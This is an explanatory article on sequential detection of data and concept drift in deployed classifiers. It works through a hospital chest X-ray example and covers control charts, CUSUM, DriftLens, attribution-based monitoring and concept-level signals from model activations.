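# Sequential detection of drift in deployed classifiers

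## What drift is and what a sequential detector does

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Its developers fit it to a fixed set of labelled examples, test it, and deploy it on new data that keep arriving. *Drift* is a change over time in the probability distribution behind those data. Sequential detection of drift means checking the data as they arrive and raising an alarm soon after such a change, with few false alarms. The statistical methods come largely from factory inspection in the 1950s, and much of the vocabulary comes from machine-learning research of the 1980s.

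Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on every chest X-ray to detect pneumonia, where $X$ is the image and $Y$ is whether the patient has pneumonia. The classifier returns a prediction within seconds, but the hospital does not learn $Y$ until several weeks later, after laboratory results and follow-up visits have settled the diagnosis. At the end of each day, the hospital therefore has that day's images and predictions but cannot yet count the errors.

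The example resembles a real case. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 emerged. During the first wave, the classifier's AUROC, a score for how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, hardly changed. A comparison of images and model outputs that used no labels detected the change in the data after some delay. Few hospitals have this kind of monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

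### Input drift, label shift and concept drift

At any moment the pair $(X, Y)$ follows a joint distribution, which factorises in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

Each factor is a place where a change can enter.

*Input drift* is a change in $P(X)$. For example, the hospital opens a geriatric ward, and the classifier starts to receive many more images of old patients, some with pacemakers. In the pure case, $P(Y\mid X)$ does not change, so any given image is as likely to show pneumonia as it was before. This is also called covariate shift or virtual drift.

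*Label shift* is a change in $P(Y)$, how common each class is, while each class looks the same as before. In Dolin and colleagues' example of flu season, more patients have pneumonia in January than in July, but pneumonia looks the same in both months.

*Concept drift* is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the rule linking images to labels. Suppose the hospital adopts a guideline under which faint shadowing that doctors used to ignore now counts as pneumonia. The hospital sees the same kinds of images as last month, but some of their correct labels have changed. If $P(X)$ has not changed, no statistic computed from the images alone can reveal the drift, so the hospital has to wait for labels to detect it.

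One overlap between these categories causes a good deal of confusion. Label shift also changes $P(Y\mid X)$, so on the strict definition it is a kind of concept drift, and Dolin and colleagues list changes in outcome prevalence among the causes of concept drift. Suppose a certain kind of ambiguous image is four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives such an image a 17% chance of being a true case. If winter raises the share to 15%, that chance rises to 41%. The separate name is still useful because the repair is different. After pure label shift, the hospital can in principle correct the model by re-estimating only the prevalence, whereas a new diagnostic guideline requires new labels.

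The literature uses drift terms inconsistently. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define concept drift as any change in the joint distribution, call a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ "real" drift, and list three competing definitions of "virtual" drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists several names for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ alone, including concept shift, conditional shift, permanent drift and population drift. A single event can also cause several kinds of change at once. Within weeks, the arrival of COVID-19 plausibly altered who came to hospital, how common lung infection was and what a given shadow on the lung meant.

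### How a change unfolds in time

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe each drift by the point where it starts and the point where it is complete.

In an *abrupt* change, the two points coincide. For example, the hospital installs new image-processing software on every X-ray machine overnight, and all the images look slightly different from the next morning on.

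In a *gradual* change the old and new distributions coexist for a while. The hospital replaces its machines one at a time over half a year, so that each image comes from either an old machine or a new one, and the share $w_t$ from new machines climbs from 0 to 1:

$$P_t = (1-w_t)\,P_{\text{old}} + w_t\,P_{\text{new}}.$$

An *incremental* change passes through intermediate distributions, whereas in a gradual transition the old and new distributions both stay fixed (*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, 2020). For example, as a detector panel wears out, every image is a little noisier than those of the month before, and no one could ever sort the images into an old kind and a new kind.

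A *recurring* change brings back a distribution that the hospital has seen before, as each flu season does. Whether such a change counts as drift is disputed. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves "concept drift" for changes that nobody could foresee, and treats hot summers and cold winters as part of the concept. That usage suits a hospital better, since nobody needs an alarm every December about a predictable change, but it requires the hospital's description of normal data to include Decembers.

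One afternoon of badly exposed images from a mis-set machine is an outlier, which Gama and colleagues distinguish from drift. They also observe that many methods assume sudden changes that do not recur, although mixtures of patterns are common in practice. This assumption matters for detection because an abrupt change produces its full difference on the first day, while a worn panel may take months to produce a difference large enough for any test to detect.

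### Two meanings of "concept"

The "concept" in "concept drift" is what a learner is trying to learn. In *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) wrote about learning a description of a concept from noisy examples when the concept may change over time. Later researchers define the concept as $P(Y\mid X)$ or, like Cerqueira and colleagues, as the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$.

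In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a "concept" is instead a human-readable property, such as "striped" or "indoors", that a model represents in its activations (the numbers its layers compute for each input). The pneumonia classifier, for example, might have such an *internal concept* for pacemakers. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) recorded the typical activations that photographs of Indian roads produce in a model, then fed the model images of Turkish roads. The Turkish images were consistently further from that pattern than Indian images held back for comparison, although both sets showed roads. *DriftScope* (2026) uses "concept-level drift" in this second sense. It studies image generators adapted to a new purpose and measures which properties become more or less common in a set of images.

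The hospital example shows how the two senses differ. When the geriatric ward opens, the pacemaker concept becomes active more often, but the rule for pneumonia doesn't change. A new guideline changes that rule without affecting any activations. A model with frozen weights computes its activations from the image alone, so a shift in their distribution always means that $P(X)$ has changed, but it doesn't directly show whether $P(Y\mid X)$ has.

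### Why one test on one batch is not monitoring

A monitor compares newer data with *reference data*, a sample that defines normal behaviour. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) set aside 2,000 chest X-rays for this purpose, separate from the images they used to calibrate their models. The hospital's best choice is probably images from its own first months of service, once staff have confirmed that the classifier works there. Training images from other hospitals make a poor reference because they already differ from local images on the first day, and a monitor would keep detecting that difference.

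With a reference in hand, the obvious procedure is a test every evening. The hospital compares the day's images with the reference and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. It raises an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05. On one evening this is sound, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. But if nothing changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

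$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79,$$

and over a year the hospital should expect $365 \times 0.05 \approx 18$ of them. Tests that share one reference sample are not quite independent, which alters the 79% but leaves the 18 as it is, because expected counts add up whether or not the tests are related. A stricter daily level only postpones the trouble: with independent tests at any fixed level, a false alarm is certain to come eventually.

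Kore and colleagues plotted their p-values through the pandemic against a threshold of 0.05, without correcting for multiple comparisons. This is reasonable for testing whether a method reacts to a known event, but a hospital that used the same threshold for a daily alarm would get the false alarms calculated above.

A second weakness of a one-day test is that it discards evidence from earlier days. Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients and varied the sample size. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1 at any size of shift they tried. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. A hospital that takes a few hundred X-rays a day could miss such a shift every evening, even if a month of images, tested together, would clearly reveal it.

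### Average run length and detection delay

A *sequential detector* is a rule that the hospital applies after every observation or batch to decide whether to raise an alarm or let the stream continue. It may use only the data seen so far. We write $\tau$ for the time of its first alarm. Two quantities describe how well the detector works.

The *average run length* (ARL) is the expected time to a false alarm, $\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]$, where $\tau$ is the time of the alarm and the subscript $\infty$ means that no change ever occurs. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. The *detection delay*, $\tau - \nu$, is the time from a real change at time $\nu$ to the alarm.

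For independent daily tests at level $\alpha$, the ARL is $1/\alpha$, so the 5% test has an ARL of 20 days. Industrial charts traditionally place their limits at three standard deviations. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* calculates that these limits give $\alpha = 0.0027$ and about 370 points between false alarms. To see the drawback of the wider limits, suppose the hospital reduces each day's images to one number. While nothing changes, each day's number is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an alarm sounds when it passes the limit in either direction. The figures below are calculated from the normal distribution and include the day of the alarm.

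| Limit (standard deviations) | ARL, no change | Mean days to alarm after a shift of 1 | Mean days to alarm after a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 20 days | 6 | 2 |
| 2.58 | about 100 days | 17 | 4 |
| 3.00 | about 370 days | 44 | 6 |

Moving the limit from 1.96 to 3 makes false alarms about 18 times rarer but delays detection of the smaller shift about sevenfold. Changing the limit can't improve both. A different rule can offer a better trade-off, mainly by carrying evidence over from one day to the next, but it also needs a limit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show this with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, far too little to see by eye. A detector that accumulates evidence raises the alarm 60 observations after the change when its threshold is 2, but gives a false alarm at observation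 112 when its threshold is 1. They point out that sixty observations take two months at one a day and one second at sixty a second, so the hospital has to use its own volume of X-rays to convert each delay into time. If the detector runs on errors, the hospital must also add the weeks it waits for labels.

ARL is an average, so a high value can be falsely reassuring. With an ARL of 370 days, the daily test still has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in the first year.

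Delay is harder to define, because it depends on when the change comes and on the data just before it. In 1971, Gary Lorden used the expected delay under the worst change time and the worst preceding data. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes his work as the first minimax theory of the problem. Moshe Pollak later proposed a less pessimistic definition that keeps the worst change time but averages over the preceding data. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) still presents both.

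All of these figures depend on how the data behave when nothing is wrong. The usual assumption is that normal observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Xie and colleagues start from this assumption, and Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, builds it into the baseline "no change" hypothesis. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) reports that stream learning assumes it within each single concept. But X-rays from the same week of a flu outbreak resemble one another, so they are not independent. January also differs from July every year, so a detector without a seasonal baseline will raise alarms over normal seasonal changes. The hospital's mix of patients also changes as a neighbourhood ages or a nearby clinic closes. This shifts $P(X)$, even though the classifier may still be as accurate as before on each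 kind of patient.

### From control charts to data streams

The problem first arose in factories. Walter Shewhart's control chart, from the 1920s, compares each new measurement of a product with fixed limits and ignores earlier measurements, much like the hospital's evening test. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running total that small but persistent deviations push upward until it crosses a threshold. Page also defined the average run length as the expected number of articles sampled before anyone takes action. When quality is good, it measures the expense of false alarms, and when quality is bad, it measures the scrap produced before someone intervenes. Page's scheme was a heuristic, but later results supported it for independent data with known distributions before and after the change. Lorden showed in 1971 that it comes close to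 the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare, and later work proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal.

Machine learning researchers took up the question separately. In *Beyond Incremental Processing*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) asked how a learner should tell whether a failed prediction reflects noise or the beginning of drift, and built a program called STAGGER that could tolerate both. A quality inspector who finds one bad part faces the same question. Data-stream learning, the study of models that process examples one at a time as they arrive, combined the two traditions. The Drift Detection Method (2004) puts control limits around a classifier's error rate, and ADWIN (2007) compares the averages of the older and newer parts of a window of recent data. The two fields now differ largely in vocabulary. For example, *Monitoring the calibration of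 probability forecasts* (2025) applies a CUSUM to an image classifier's predicted probabilities and presents the method as both process monitoring and concept drift detection.

Cerqueira and colleagues note that most of the stream detectors track the model's performance, so they need $Y$ soon after each prediction. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) examines the effect of late labels in a simulated mental-health application that handles 300 cases a day. The detector raised an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell more than 5% below its starting value. With instant labels, the alarm came shortly after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for that kind of outcome, the simulation ended before the detector raised an alarm. The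 hospital's labels are weeks late, so to get a prompt alarm it has to monitor something it can measure on the day of the X-ray.

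## Choosing what to measure: inputs, outputs and internal concepts

On the day of the X-ray, the hospital has the image, the classifier's output and the numbers the classifier computed in between. To compare one day with another, a monitor has to reduce these to a single number or a short vector per batch. With a frozen model, every summary depends only on the images, so none can detect pure concept drift. The choice of summary determines which kinds of input drift produce a large difference between days and which are missed.

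Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, shows this limit on synthetic streams. Detectors that compared inputs missed every pure change in $P(Y\mid X)$. Detectors that tracked the error rate raised alarms when only $P(X)$ had changed, and they are designed to treat every alarm as concept drift. Oda argues that mistaking input drift for concept drift is harmful, because retraining in response to input drift wastes labels and can make the model's probabilities less reliable.

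### Raw inputs

The easiest signals to compute are simple properties of the input, such as the brightness and contrast of each image, the patient's age and the model of the X-ray machine. The hospital compares each day's average or histogram with the reference data. If brightness jumps, a technician knows roughly where to look for the cause.

The pixels themselves are harder to use because an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of a million numbers, so a monitor usually compresses it first. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference images vary most and keeps only each image's coordinates along those directions. *Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) applied PCA to two sets of 64-by-64-pixel images of simple shapes and found that 42 coordinates held about 80% of the variance in one set and 8 held about the same share in the other.

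Testing input features one at a time can miss a change in how they occur together. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) generated two normally distributed features and raised the correlation between them from 0 to 0.2 without changing the distribution of either one. With 50,000 samples before and after the change, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 for the separate features.

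Testing raw inputs also raises alarms about changes that don't affect the classifier's predictions. In another of Mougan and colleagues' simulations, a feature unrelated to the target shifted by one standard deviation. The input test flagged the shift, but the model's predictions did not change. The same would happen at the hospital if its machines began printing the date in a different font in the corner of each image.

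### Predicted classes and confidence

The classifier already outputs a probability of pneumonia for each image, so the hospital can monitor the daily share of positive predictions or the distribution of the probabilities. This requires almost no extra computation and works even when a vendor keeps the model's internals secret.

The share of positive predictions changes under label shift. Suppose the classifier correctly flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. When 5% of patients have pneumonia, it flags $0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.1=13.5\%$ of images. When prevalence rises to 15% in winter, which is a real but predictable change, it flags 20.5%.

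Opposite changes in the inputs can cancel out in the output. Mougan and colleagues take the model $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, with $x_1$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and swap the two ranges. Both inputs change, but their sum keeps the same distribution. At the hospital, a new machine might lower the pneumonia scores while an older group of patients raises them.

A fall in average confidence, meaning the probability the model gives to its chosen class, can suggest that images have become unfamiliar. It isn't a dependable sign, because neural networks can be confident about images unlike anything in their training data. The hospital needs labels to check whether the probabilities are still right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* presents a CUSUM that compares predicted probabilities with outcomes and requires no access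 to the model's internals. The paper contrasts this with a 2023 proposal by Zhang, Bui and Apley to monitor a fitted model's score vector, which holds one derivative of the likelihood for every parameter. Their method suits a regression with ten coefficients better than a network with thousands of parameters or more.

### Embeddings and DriftLens

Just before its output, a neural network typically represents each input as a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand activations, called an *embedding*. An embedding is much smaller than an input image but keeps more detail than the final probability. The monitor needs access to the network's internals to read the embedding. Because the embedding's coordinates have no names, an alarm doesn't show what has changed in the inputs.

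DriftLens, from Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, turns the embeddings of a batch into one distance for the whole batch and one for each predicted class. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, DriftLens computes the embedding of every training example. For most of the models in the study this was a vector of 768 numbers.
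2. PCA reduces the embeddings, by default to 150 coordinates for the batch as a whole and 75 for each class. DriftLens then records the mean vector $\mu_b$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_b$ of each group, as if the points followed a multivariate normal distribution.
3. It draws 10,000 random windows from the held-out test set, each as large as the windows it will use in service, and measures how far each lies from the training data. It discards the largest 1% of these distances and takes the largest remaining one as the threshold.
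4. In service, it cuts the stream into windows of fixed size and signals drift in any window whose distance exceeds the threshold.

The distance is the Fréchet distance between two normal distributions:

$$d(b,w)=\lVert\mu_b-\mu_w\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_b+\Sigma_w-2\sqrt{\Sigma_b\Sigma_w}\right),$$

where $w$ stands for the new window. In one dimension this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.4, the distance is $0.09+0.16=0.25$. Two sets of embeddings with the same mean and covariance have distance zero, however much they differ in other ways. PCA can hide a change as well. It discards the directions in which the training data hardly varied, and an unfamiliar device might activate the network along exactly those.

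Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens in 17 use cases, each pairing a classifier with a dataset of text, images or speech. In most, they withheld a class during training and introduced it later. For example, a classifier trained on world, business and sports news was then given articles on science and technology. In others, they blurred the images, or added faces from racial groups or speakers with accents that were missing from the training data. They mixed drifted examples into windows at rates from 0% to 20%. They scored each detector by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on clean windows and its average accuracy on drifted ones, so a detector that always raises an alarm scores zero.

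DriftLens had the best score in 15 of the 17 cases. On the larger datasets it averaged 0.82, against 0.57 for the best of four standard two-sample tests applied to the same embeddings. On the smaller ones it averaged 0.92 against 0.69. Its sensitivity varied widely between tasks. With windows of 500 news articles, it detected 83% of the windows in which 5% of the articles were on the new topic. With windows of 500 faces, it detected only 7% of the windows in which 10% of the faces came from the new groups.

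DriftLens's margin over the other tests is probably due partly to how each method set its threshold. On speech, with windows of 1,000 clips, all four other tests raised an alarm on every clean window. They compared new data with training data at the conventional 0.05 level. A network tends to embed its training examples differently from unseen ones, so a sensitive test will detect a real difference even when there is no drift. DriftLens also used training data as its reference, but it allowed for this difference by setting its threshold on held-out data. The other tests might have done much better with thresholds set the same way.

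DriftLens has a milder form of the same problem. Discarding the largest 1% of distances should give about one false alarm per 100 clean windows. On speech, the actual rate rose from 3% to 7% to 16% as the windows grew from 500 to 1,000 to 2,000 clips. At 16%, the average run length is about 6 windows instead of 100. This is probably because windows drawn repeatedly from one test set reproduce the random variation within that set but not the fixed difference between it and fresh data. Larger windows reduce the random variation, so the fixed difference stands out more.

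Computing a distance for each class helps explain an alarm. Greco and colleagues trained a classifier on forests, glaciers, mountains, buildings and streets, then added pictures of the sea. The distances for glaciers and mountains grew most, probably because the classifier assigned many sea pictures to those classes, while the distance for forests hardly changed. Per-class distances require enough predictions in each class. A hospital with 300 X-rays a day and 13.5% positive predictions gets about 40 predicted pneumonia cases a day, and a covariance matrix with 75 coordinates needs more than 75 cases to have full rank. Two days of data would barely be enough, and the estimate would be noisy.

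In *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025) applied a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, to three kinds of vision network under simulated drift. They report that the test can detect unexpected drops in accuracy without directly examining the outputs.

### Feature attributions

An attribution divides a single prediction among the input features. The most common kind is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. For each feature, it averages how much the expected prediction changes when that feature's value becomes known, over all the sets of other features that might already be known. The values $S_j(x)$ add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one:

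$$\sum_j S_j(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature $j$ is $S_j(x)=a_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $a_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_j$ its mean in the reference data. In the example of the swapped ranges, the average attribution of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 and that of $x_2$ falls from 0 to −1, so both averages shift even though the changes cancel in the prediction.

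Mougan and colleagues propose monitoring these vectors by training a simple second classifier to tell reference attributions from new ones. If it does no better than chance, they conclude that the features interact with the model as before. In the experiment with two correlated features, the target was roughly their product. Tests on each feature separately had detected no change, but the same tests on the attributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. The feature unrelated to the target caused no alarm, since the model gave it essentially no weight. On US census data, they trained a model to predict long commutes in California in 2014 and applied it to other states and Puerto Rico in 2018. The attributions differed most in Puerto Rico, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

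Exact Shapley values generally take a lot of computation, but fast algorithms exist for models built from decision trees. With 20 features, each feature's exact value is an average over more than 500,000 sets of the other features. All of this evidence comes from tables with named columns, and Mougan and colleagues leave open the question of images and text. One difficulty with X-rays is that the same pixel may show a lung in one image and a shoulder in the next.

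They also acknowledge that the method can't detect concept drift. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) addresses that gap with a test that requires labels. The test checks for a change in the model's risk (its expected loss) and traces the change to features and their interactions.

### Three ways to obtain a named concept

Radiologists think about concepts such as pacemakers and drains, so a signal based on these concepts would let them see at once what has changed. To get such a signal, the hospital has to locate the concept in the network's activations or build a network that computes it explicitly.

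A *concept vector* is a direction in the space of activations. To find one for pacemakers, staff collect images with and without them, record the embedding $h(x)$ of each, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the pacemaker side. The score of a new image is $v\cdot h(x)$, and the daily signal can be the average score or the share of images above a cutoff. Been Kim and colleagues popularised this approach in 2018. Its main drawback is that every concept needs a set of labelled examples.

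Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, obtain the vector from a phrase instead. They use CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, which places matching images and texts close together in a shared space. A linear map, fitted once on ordinary photographs, converts another vision model's embeddings into that space. The score is the cosine similarity between the mapped embedding and CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "indoors". On a dataset with 28 annotated attributes, these scores ranked images with an attribute above images without it about 80% of the time, but most of the models did little better than chance at recognising digits. CLIP was trained mainly on web images, so the hospital should test the phrase "surgical drain" on labelled chest X-rays before relying on it to detect drains.

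In a *concept bottleneck* model, one part of the network predicts a list of concepts from the image, and a second part, usually linear, predicts the class from that list alone. A drift detector can monitor the concept predictions directly, and the coefficients of the second part show how much each concept affects the predicted class. Developers need concept labels to train the model, which may lose accuracy if their list leaves out something useful.

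A *sparse autoencoder* needs no list in advance. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder re-expresses the embedding $h$ as a much longer vector $z$ in which only a few entries are above zero for any one image:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$. The first term keeps the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$, and the second penalises non-zero entries of $z$, so most of them stay at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a *feature*, which researchers name after training by looking at the images that activate it most.

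The hospital can track each feature's daily firing rate, which is the share of images in which the feature is above zero. With 10,000 features, each tested daily at the 1% level, it should expect 100 false flags a day, so it needs either a correction for multiple tests or a short list of features that matter. The reconstruction error is also useful to track because it may rise when images contain something that the autoencoder's features can't represent.

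The names given to internal concepts are also uncertain. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) uses a related method to describe components of CLIP as sparse combinations of common English words. One component responded most strongly to clothing with butterflies on it. The method described it with "butterfly", minus "roses", plus "grizzlies", but no word for clothing. If a monitor reported a rise in this component as "more butterflies", its users would look for the wrong change in the inputs.

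### Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection

Wijaya and colleagues compared concept signals with the alternatives on images whose contents they controlled completely. Each image in the first dataset, dSprites, shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, at one of six sizes and with varying rotation and horizontal and vertical position. They used 100,000 of these images, and the task was to recognise the shape. The second dataset, 3dshapes, shows coloured solids in a room. They used 50,000 of these images, and the task was to identify which of 32 combinations of shape and size each one showed.

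Their method, Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection, first trains a bottleneck that predicts every one of these factors. It then passes two batches through the concept predictors, one from the reference data and one that may have shifted, and tests each concept for a difference. One version uses the predicted probabilities. The other uses only the most likely value of each concept and counts how often each value occurs. The method reports a shift at the 5% level if at least one concept differs. To show which concepts are responsible, it divides the test statistic $t_i$ of each by the total:

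$$\mathrm{CSS}_i=\frac{t_i}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}t_l}.$$

Wijaya and colleagues altered the second batch by removing images of one class, changing how common a concept value was, adding noise, or moving or distorting the images. They call a change in a concept's frequency "concept shift", but it is a form of input drift. They used batches of 10 to 10,000 images and repeated each configuration 100 times. For comparison, they ran the same tests on PCA coordinates, on random projections of the pixels, and on the outputs of an ordinary classifier trained only for the main task.

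When Wijaya and colleagues removed images of one shape from dSprites, the concept signals and the classifier's outputs both revealed the change, while PCA and random projections did not. The concept signals also revealed changes in the mix of sizes or positions. The classifier's predicted classes never revealed these changes, even with 10,000 images, and its probabilities did so only sometimes, with large batches. Their explanation is that a network trained to recognise shapes keeps little information about anything else.

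Whether those extra detections are useful depends on the purpose of monitoring. A classifier that ignores position is unaffected when positions change, so an alarm about them is a nuisance unless the change is an early sign of something else. The experiment also differs from a hospital's situation because the bottleneck was a separate network trained on labelled concepts, so its activations describe the images rather than what the ordinary classifier represents. A hospital could remove this difference by deploying the bottleneck as its classifier, but on 3dshapes that would have reduced accuracy from 100% to 91%.

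The share-of-total scores always add up to 1, even if nothing has changed, so a large share is not by itself evidence of drift. In the version that counts predicted values, a concept with more possible values also tends to have a larger statistic. With no change, a chi-squared statistic averages one less than the number of values, which is 39 for the 40 rotations in dSprites and 2 for the three shapes. The shares would be easier to compare if each concept were first measured against its normal variation.

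A concept signal can mislead. When Wijaya and colleagues added random noise to the dSprites images, the scores for size and rotation moved most, even though noise doesn't change a shape's size. The noise changed how well the concept predictors worked, but a monitor that plots only their outputs would show a change in size.

### Following concepts over time

As in the tests above, Moayeri and colleagues compared two fixed datasets: ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and ObjectNet, whose pictures were taken inside people's homes and on which ImageNet models do badly. Similarity scores for the concept "indoors" were clearly higher in ObjectNet, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test confirmed the difference. They suggest that a model's operator could keep a bank of such concepts and automatically flag any that shift significantly in a stream, but they did not build that monitor.

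Bu and Gandelsman tracked concepts over time using photographs of cars from different model years. For each concept, they selected the five components of CLIP that best matched its name, measured how much those components contributed to CLIP's output, and compared this with whether each car had the property. The average correlation was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". This supports using activations to estimate how common a concept is, but the study does not include a test for drift or a rule for raising an alarm.

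DriftLens processes a stream but tests each window separately, like the hospital's evening test. The calibration CUSUM described earlier accumulates evidence across observations, but it uses predicted probabilities and labels, not internal concepts. A brief literature search found no published sequential test on the activations of named concepts, though it was too narrow to establish that none exists. There is no obvious technical obstacle, since the hospital could feed a daily firing rate for "pacemaker" to a sequential detector as it would any other number.

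### What a change in a concept signal means

An alarm on a concept signal may mean that the concept has become more common, but three other events can easily be mistaken for this, and some of them may not change the signal.

| Event | What has changed | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The concept becomes more or less common | The share of images that show it | Label a sample of images for the concept |
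| Its detector fires on different things | How often it fires when the concept is present or absent | Label a sample for the concept and compare the detector's error rates |
| The classifier relies on it more or less | The effect of the concept's activation on the prediction | Remove or replace that activation and compare predictions |
| Developers update the model | The activations that the same image produces | Run stored images through both versions |

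While the model is frozen, the same image always produces the same activation. The match between a detector's activations and the concept can therefore change only because the incoming images have changed. Someone has to look at the images to establish whether this has happened, so the check requires labels for the concept, though not for pneumonia.

Suppose the hospital monitors a "surgical drain" detector that outputs 1 or 0 for each image. If $\pi$ is the share of images with a drain, $t$ the rate at which the detector fires on them and $f$ the rate at which it fires on other images, then its average activation is

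$$r=\pi t+(1-\pi)f.$$

In March the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a drain. The detector fires on 90 of those and on 18 of the other 900, so $r=0.108$. In April surgeons use drains half as often, and another ward introduces a monitoring device with a similar tube. Now 50 images show a drain and 50 show the new device, and the detector fires on 45 of each. It still fires on 18 of the remaining 900, so the average activation is again 0.108.

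A drift test that monitors only this average can't raise a justified alarm, whether or not it is sequential. But the share of images activating the detector that showed a drain fell from 83% in March to 42% in April. If a radiologist looked at 30 of these images chosen at random, she would find about 25 drains at the March rate, with a standard deviation of 2, and about 12 or 13 at the April rate.

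That fall could mean that the detector now responds to something new, or only that drains have become rarer. If drains had become rarer and nobody had introduced a device, the detector would have fired on 45 drains and about 19 other images, and the share of real drains would still have dropped to 70%. The hospital can distinguish the two explanations by estimating the rate $f$. The radiologist's sample suggests that about 63 of April's 108 activations were on images without a drain. There are about 950 such images, so $f$ has risen from 2% to 6.6%. Estimating missed drains takes more work because they make up only 5 of the 892 images on which the detector didn't fire, and a random sample of 100 of those images would more often than not contain none.

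The full embedding may show a difference that the single score doesn't, since the new device probably differs from a drain along other directions. Greco and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is uncertain. With windows of 1,000 examples, 5% of them drifted, as in April, DriftLens detected 98% of the windows with articles on a new topic but only 4% of the windows with faces from new groups.

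A network can represent a property without using it, so finding a concept in the embedding doesn't show that the classifier relies on it. Bu and Gandelsman replaced the contributions of the least important 80% of CLIP's components with their averages, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about 5%. The hospital can test a single concept in the same way by replacing the "drain" part of each embedding with its average value, running the rest of the classifier, and recording how much the pneumonia probability changes. This requires a second pass through part of the network, but no labels.

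If the final layer is linear and takes the concept as a direct input, the concept's weight in the pneumonia score is fixed while the model is frozen. A concept in an earlier layer can affect the score differently depending on the rest of the image. Suppose the classifier uses signs of surgery, such as drains, mainly when the lungs are hard to make out. If a worn detector panel makes more images blurry, the classifier will rely on drains more, even though drains are no more common and are detected as accurately as before.

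### When the model itself changes

All of these comparisons assume that the model itself has not changed. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes the weights and therefore the activations. A concept vector fitted to the old embeddings may then have a different meaning, and a sparse autoencoder may reconstruct the new embeddings badly. Concept scores can therefore jump on the day of an update even if the patients and machines are the same as the day before.

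The hospital can separate the two causes if it has kept a fixed set of images. Let $m(\text{model},\text{images})$ be the average concept score that a model gives to a set of images. The total change is then

$$\begin{aligned}&m(\text{new},\text{recent})-m(\text{old},\text{stored})\\&\quad=[m(\text{new},\text{recent})-m(\text{new},\text{stored})]+[m(\text{new},\text{stored})-m(\text{old},\text{stored})].\end{aligned}$$

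The first bracket compares recent images with stored ones under the same model, so it measures input drift. The second compares two models on the same images, so it measures the effect of the update. Suppose the average drain score was 0.11 on the stored images under the old model and is 0.16 on this week's images under the new one. If the new model gives the stored images an average score of 0.15, 0.04 of the rise comes from the update and 0.01 from the change in images.

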